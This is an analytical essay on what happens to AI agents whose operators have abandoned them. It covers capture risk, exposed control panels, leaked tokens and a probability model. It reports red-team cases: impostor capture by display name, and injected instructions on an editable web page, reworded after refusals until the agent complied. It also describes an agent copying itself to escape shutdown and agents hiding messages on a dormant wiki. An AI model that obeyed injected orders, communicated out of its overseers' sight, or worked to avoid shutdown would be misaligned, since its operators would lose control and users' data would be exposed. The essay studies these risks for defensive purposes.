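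| Money | A bank card expires, but a cryptocurrency wallet stays open | Anyone who obtains the wallet's key | As soon as they have the key |
| Credentials for other services | Many keep working for years | Anyone who copies them | Minutes after a leak |
| Channel for orders | A chat account stays open; an email domain or phone number lapses | An impostor, or the next holder of the domain or number | At once for an impostor; 35 to 80 days after a .com domain expires |
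| Memory and instruction files | They stay as they are unless the agent edits them | Anyone the agent obeys | One conversation |
| Names it reads from | Websites, packages, skills and models lapse one by one | The next holder of each name | At once for a deleted PyPI package; 35 to 80 days for a .com domain |

Whether an abandoned agent stops or is captured can depend on which lapses first, the payment for its server or its operator's domain. Suppose an operator who sends the agent orders by email, from an address at their own .com domain, dies in March. The domain expires on 1 June, and the registry releases it 80 days later, on 20 August. If the bank card that pays for the server expires in July, the agent stops before anyone can buy the domain. If the card lasts until the end of December, someone who buys the domain on its release has more than four months to send orders from the operator's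 old address.

### Five outcomes

An abandoned agent can end up in one of five situations:

- It stops, because a payment fails, a key expires or a component disappears.
- It runs on alone, with nobody directing it.
- A third party captures it whole and directs what it does.
- It loses one part to someone else, such as its model key, and keeps running.
- A provider or the authorities shut it down.

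Losing part of an agent is not always clearly different from losing all of it. PlugX took orders from a single address, so whoever held that address controlled every infected machine. An agent may accept orders through chat, email and a control panel, and it may also act on text it finds on a web page. A stranger who takes over one of these routes has captured the agent if it follows their orders. A thief who copies its model key gains something valuable but no control over what the agent does.

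Some risks remain after an abandoned agent stops running. If its server shuts down because a payment card has expired, the agent's keys to other services still work, as did most of the leaked keys that GitGuardian retested after several years. Anyone who finds a copy of the agent's files on an old disk or in a public code repository can use those keys without starting the agent.

Providers can shut down an agent by closing its server account or cancelling its model key. They usually need a reason, such as an unpaid bill or a complaint, and a quiet agent whose bills are paid automatically gives them neither.

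### Capture and stopping as a race

A simple model helps to separate two questions: which end comes first, and how long the agent stays alone. Suppose that every month the agent faces a constant chance *c* of capture and a constant chance *s* of stopping for any reason, including a shutdown. In any short interval, the chance that one of the two happens is proportional to *c* + *s*, and capture makes up *c* of that total. Neither chance changes with time, so the share is the same in every interval:

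- Capture comes before stopping with probability *c* / (*c* + *s*).
- The agent is still alone after *T* months with probability exp(−(*c* + *s*)*T*), because it has to escape both ends in every interval until then.

If an abandoned agent is captured at a rate of *c* = 0.05 per month and stops running at a rate of *s* = 0.10 per month, capture comes first in 0.05 / 0.15, or one third, of cases. The agent runs alone for 1 / 0.15 months on average, a little under seven. After a year (*T* = 12), the chance that it is still running alone is exp(−1.8), about 17%. There is about a 28% chance that it has been captured and a 55% chance that it has stopped.

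These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured either chance for abandoned agents, but they show that one answer can change without the other. If both chances double, capture still comes first one time in three, but only about 3% of agents are still running alone after a year.

The model leaves out cases where someone steals part of an agent, such as a credential, but the agent keeps running. If thieves copied credentials at an additional rate of 0.10 a month, the probability that an agent would still be running alone after a year with nothing stolen would fall to exp(−3), about 5%. Partial theft could easily be the most common outcome, because copying a key is quicker than learning to direct somebody else's agent.

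### Whose orders an agent follows

In February 2026 Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them. Each agent had an owner, an email account and a place on a chat server. Two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. The team gave the agents unrestricted use of their machines and ignored OpenClaw's advice to keep strangers out of their chat channels. The results therefore show what can go wrong in a loosely secured set-up, but not how often agents in general fail.

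The agents carried out most requests from people other than their owners, as long as the requests did not look harmful. One gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, and then the full text of nine, after the stranger cited a deadline. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number contained in an email, but disclosed it when the same person asked for the whole email.

One researcher changed their chat display name to match that of an agent's owner. In the channel the researcher had already used, the agent compared account numbers and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the false name. On the impostor's orders, it deleted its memory and instruction files, changed its name and reassigned administrative access. This amounts to capturing a whole agent with only a display name, though the real owner was still there to repair the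 damage.

Another researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to save a link to it in its memory. The researcher could edit the web page that held the document, and later added invented holidays, each with special instructions. The agent refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal until it complied. The agent tried to manipulate another agent into shutting down, and removed people from the server. It also gave the link to another agent without being asked. Anyone who took over the page's address would have gained the same influence without having to persuade the agent.

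Shapira and colleagues attribute these failures partly to the way language models work. A model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. OpenClaw's instructions also name the owner in plain text, and the model has nothing to check the name against. The team argues that better engineering can fix some of the weaknesses, but that this one is more fundamental.

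The agents did resist some attacks. One refused more than 14 variations on a trick that used fake system commands, and another refused to forge the sender of an email. Two agents rejected an email whose author claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They checked by messaging the owner's chat account and got a reply that all was well, but an impostor in control of that account would have sent the same reply. An abandoned agent that made this check would be asking whoever now held its operator's old account.

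An owner's presence also limited the harm. One agent agreed to leave the server and stopped answering other people after a researcher pressured it, accusing it of violating their privacy. Its owner reversed this with a single message. When the same agent wiped its own email program at a stranger's request, the owner reinstalled the program by hand. An abandoned agent would have no owner to undo such damage.

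None of the six agents was abandoned, and the researchers already knew where to find them. Newer models may resist such tricks better, but an abandoned agent may keep using the model its operator chose until the provider withdraws it.

### Open control panels and leaked tokens

An attacker who can reach an agent's control panel may not need to persuade the agent to do what they want. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 OpenClaw control panels reachable from the public internet on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Most required a secret token before a visitor could do anything. MITRE (2026) reports that one researcher found hundreds of exposed OpenClaw interfaces that January, and classes the result as access to credentials and the ability to run commands.

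Fogel and Cohen (2026), in *Caught in the Wild*, set up a decoy that imitated an OpenClaw panel. The first probes arrived within minutes, and within hours attackers were sending commands written for OpenClaw. At that speed, a stranger could take over an exposed agent with weak authentication long before anyone noticed that its operator had gone.

In February the security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 exposed copies of OpenClaw and judged 63% of those it observed to be vulnerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. It linked 549 copies to earlier breaches, but this does not show that an attacker directed those agents or whether anyone was still looking after them.

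Operators responded to the warnings. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) compares SecurityScorecard's later peak of 135,000 exposed agents with a Censys count of 63,070 on 31 March. The two companies' methods differ somewhat, and closing an agent's panel to outsiders takes it out of the count without removing the agent. Only operators who were still paying attention could respond, so abandoned agents may make up a growing share of those that stayed exposed, although new installations also added to the total.

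Software that people run without maintaining it tends to stay vulnerable. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year to find servers running Ollama, a program that runs language models on a user's own machine and has no built-in login. Across five known flaws, only 0.43% to 2.90% of the addresses with a vulnerable version ever upgraded. Overall security improved mainly because old servers disappeared and new ones ran newer versions.

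Leaked tokens can also give outsiders access. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, launched in January 2026 with its database open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database exposed 1.5 million tokens, each enough to take over an agent's Moltbook account. Moltbook's team closed the last gap a little over three hours after Wiz first made contact. The tokens did not give control of the agents behind the accounts, but some private messages also contained keys to OpenAI's service. Only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered accounts, and the site could not tell whether an account belonged to an agent or to a person using a script.

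Wiz also found that outsiders could rewrite posts, and altered one to prove it. Agents read posts on the site, so an attacker could have shown instructions to many of them at once. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* warns more generally that attackers can hide instructions in emails or web pages that an agent reads. The researcher's editable constitution shows that this can work, but neither Wiz nor CrowdStrike describes a criminal hijacking a page to direct an abandoned agent.

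### Unused agents in offices

Many of the agents that companies neglect are much simpler. Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* looks at "agentic chatbots", such as custom versions of ChatGPT that employees have connected to company systems. It reports that 65.4% of them had never been used, although their access remained active, and that 28.8% were open to everyone in the organisation. The chatbots relied on credentials written directly into their settings for 51% of the actions they could take in outside systems.

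Token Security sells software for controlling agents, and it does not say how many chatbots it counted or how old they were, so some of the unused ones may have been only a few days old. These chatbots act only when prompted, so an unused one cannot run on alone. It resembles a dormant account, because whoever can open it gains the access it holds. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026), Itamar Apelblat, the company's chief executive, similarly compares such agents to service accounts that no longer have an owner.

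In a survey that Token Security commissioned from the Cloud Security Alliance, only 21% of respondents said they had a formal process for retiring agents. Token Security has an interest in the result, but it fits earlier cases, which showed that old accounts and keys often remain after the people who set them up have left.

### Whether anyone has captured an abandoned agent

There seems to be no documented case in which a stranger took control of an AI agent whose operator was gone. Impostors directed agents in the laboratory, but those agents had attentive owners. PlugX's controllers were gone, but it was ordinary malware, not an AI agent. Some of the accounts exposed at Moltbook may have belonged to abandoned agents, but nobody has counted them.

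The lack of a reported case is weak evidence that captures do not happen. AI agents with this much freedom have been common only since early 2026, so few have been abandoned for long. The operator is the person most likely to report a capture, but is no longer watching. Outsiders may not notice one, because the agent would still be using the same accounts.

### Reasons to expect capture

PlugX is the strongest precedent, because infected machines kept checking for commands after its makers had abandoned it. Many agents also fetch instructions on a schedule, so someone who controls the source of those instructions can direct an agent without breaking into anything.

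A buyer does not need to know that the agent exists. If the agent reads a page on the domain every half hour, its requests will appear in the buyer's logs 48 times a day. Buyers such as Sable Squirrel often start using a domain within days.

The agent's refusals protect it less when nobody is watching, because an attacker who fails can reword the request and try again. If an agent refused half of all attempts, and the attempts were independent, it would refuse five in a row only about 3% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and some agents refused every version of a trick, but an attacker with months to try can also switch to a different trick.

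SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* argues that the immediate risk from these agents comes from what they can access and how exposed they are, rather than from their autonomy. The company sells security ratings, so this view suits its business, but evidence from early 2026 mostly supports it. An AI may also be the one that takes over an abandoned resource. Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant German wiki as a private message board for about two months of 2026.

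The law might come to encourage capture. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, proposes that when nobody can trace the owner of an AI on a cloud company's servers, it should belong to the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody of it. If nobody has enough incentive to do so, governments or charities could offer bounties. Some captures would then help solve the problem of abandonment, because a new lawful owner would be responsible for what the agent does. The rule would also reward people for hunting for abandoned agents, and an operator who was only ill or away would need time to object.

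### Reasons an agent might run on alone

Many agents would be hard to find. If an agent runs on a private machine, accepts no incoming connections and reads only from large, well-maintained services, a stranger has nothing to buy and no control panel to attack, and cannot send it a message without knowing its address.

Taking over someone else's agent is also often pointless. OpenClaw is free, so an attacker can start a new agent that does exactly what they want, without having to work out what a stranger's agent can do. Thieves do steal access to AI models, but they need only the key for that. Capturing an agent is worthwhile when it holds something a new one lacks, such as money, a trusted account or a way into a company's network, but most hobby projects have none of these.

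A capable agent might also protect itself by renewing a domain before it lapses, replacing an old key and moving its savings to a new wallet. It would need a way to pay, permission to change its own accounts, and instructions or a goal that led it to take these steps. Renewal warnings often go to the operator's mailbox, which the agent may not be able to read. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested could install software and edit their own instructions, but they rarely planned ahead unless told to.

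Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out how an agent could become independent of its operator in four stages:

1. At level 1, a person pays for everything, and cancelling the agent's credentials ends it.
2. At level 2, the agent earns at least as much as it costs to run, counting model use, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. It still depends on one host, which can switch it off.
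3. At level 3, it can buy new servers and copy itself to them, so that closing one copy does not end the rest.
4. At level 4, it also changes its own methods and code as conditions change.

Qu and colleagues say that no agent has reached level 4, but they expect the technology to make it possible in the near future. Their paper gives figures that suggest how close level 2 may be. One agent reportedly earned about $200 in a week from writing more than 2,000 blog posts. Another company reports that its model can run for roughly a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. An agent with those earnings and that running cost would have about $32 a week left for servers and other costs. But the two figures come from different systems, and one good week doesn't show that an agent could keep earning that much. The paper's evidence that agents fail at most freelance work dates from 2025, so it probably understates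 what current agents can earn.

For level 3, the paper's condition is that the agent makes copies faster than others take them down. An agent that meets this condition can still die out. Suppose each copy has a 0.15 chance of creating another each month and a 0.10 chance of being shut down. The number of copies grows on average, but an agent that starts with one copy still dies out with probability 0.10 / 0.15, or two-thirds, because early losses can end it before it spreads. With ten copies, the risk falls to under 2% if the shutdowns are independent, which they would not be if a provider closed every copy on its servers on the same day.

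An agent that copies itself to avoid shutdown may also become easier to rob, because each copy gives strangers another chance to break in. Every copy needs the agent's keys, policies and memory, so an intruder who gets into one may obtain all of them. If the copies share a wallet, the least secure copy puts all the money in it at risk.

Some agents protect their keys in hardware. The agents of Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024, hold their own cryptocurrency wallets and create successors. Their software runs in a sealed part of a processor that can keep keys secret even from the person who launched the agent. This makes the keys much harder to steal, but the agents still read social media, and the hardware does not prevent a stranger from persuading them to spend their money badly.

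*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) is a work of design fiction about what could happen when the owners of AI agents die. It is built around an invented technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and an heir. The paper stages a contest between people who write such rules and people who get around them. Attackers forge a living owner's death to steal her agents, the rule-writers add checks, and in the last round an agent hires people to pose as its owner and so inherits itself. None of this has happened. Hu and Fangting write that a single agent without a deployer would make the category real, which suggests that they know of none.

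Their starting point is technically sound, however. An agent hosted on a blockchain freezes when it runs out of money, and anyone can revive it later by paying into its wallet. This affects the question of whether an agent is captured before it stops, because stopping may be only a pause for such an agent.

### Three kinds of abandoned agent

The evidence suggests that some abandoned agents are more likely to be captured than others. The figures below, like the first set, are invented, but their relative sizes are based on the cases.

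| Agent | Monthly chance of capture | Monthly chance of stopping | Capture comes first | Captured within a year | Still alone after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 0.05 | 0.10 | 33% | 28% | 17% |
| Public agent holding funds | 0.30 | 0.10 | 75% | 74% | under 1% |
| Forgotten office agent that runs on a schedule | 0.01 | 0.03 | 25% | 10% | 62% |
| Self-funded agent on open weights | 0.02 | 0.01 | 67% | 20% | 70% |

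The public agent has a known address and something worth stealing, so strangers will keep trying to take it over. The office agent is behind a company login that few outsiders can reach, and the company pays its bills along with everyone else's, so it lasts until somebody replaces the software or cleans up the accounts. A self-funded agent that runs an open-weight model on a server it pays for has no model key that a company could cancel and doesn't depend on anyone's bank card.

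In the last row, the chance of capture in any month is low, and the agent will probably still be running uncaptured after a year. But so little else can stop it that it is eventually captured in two cases out of three. Making an agent harder to stop without making it harder to capture raises the odds that someone else will end up controlling it.

The assumption of constant chances is probably wrong, and the Ollama scans show how far off it could be. Xu and colleagues saw the median address on only five days, and 26.4% of addresses on a single day. If addresses had disappeared at a constant rate with that median, about four in a million would have lasted 90 days, but 10.3% did. Part of the gap comes from machines that changed address, which makes many lifetimes look shorter than they were. An Ollama server also differs from an abandoned agent, because it is only a model that answers requests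 and may have an attentive owner. Even so, the pattern suggests a mix of brief experiments and servers that run for a very long time, and abandoned agents may well divide the same way.

An agent that has run alone for a year has shown that its bills get paid and its machine is stable, so it is probably less likely to stop next month than it was at the start. Its chance of capture, however, may rise over time. If the operator registered its domain for three years, a stranger can't take the domain over until the registration lapses. Within about 80 days after that, anyone can buy it.
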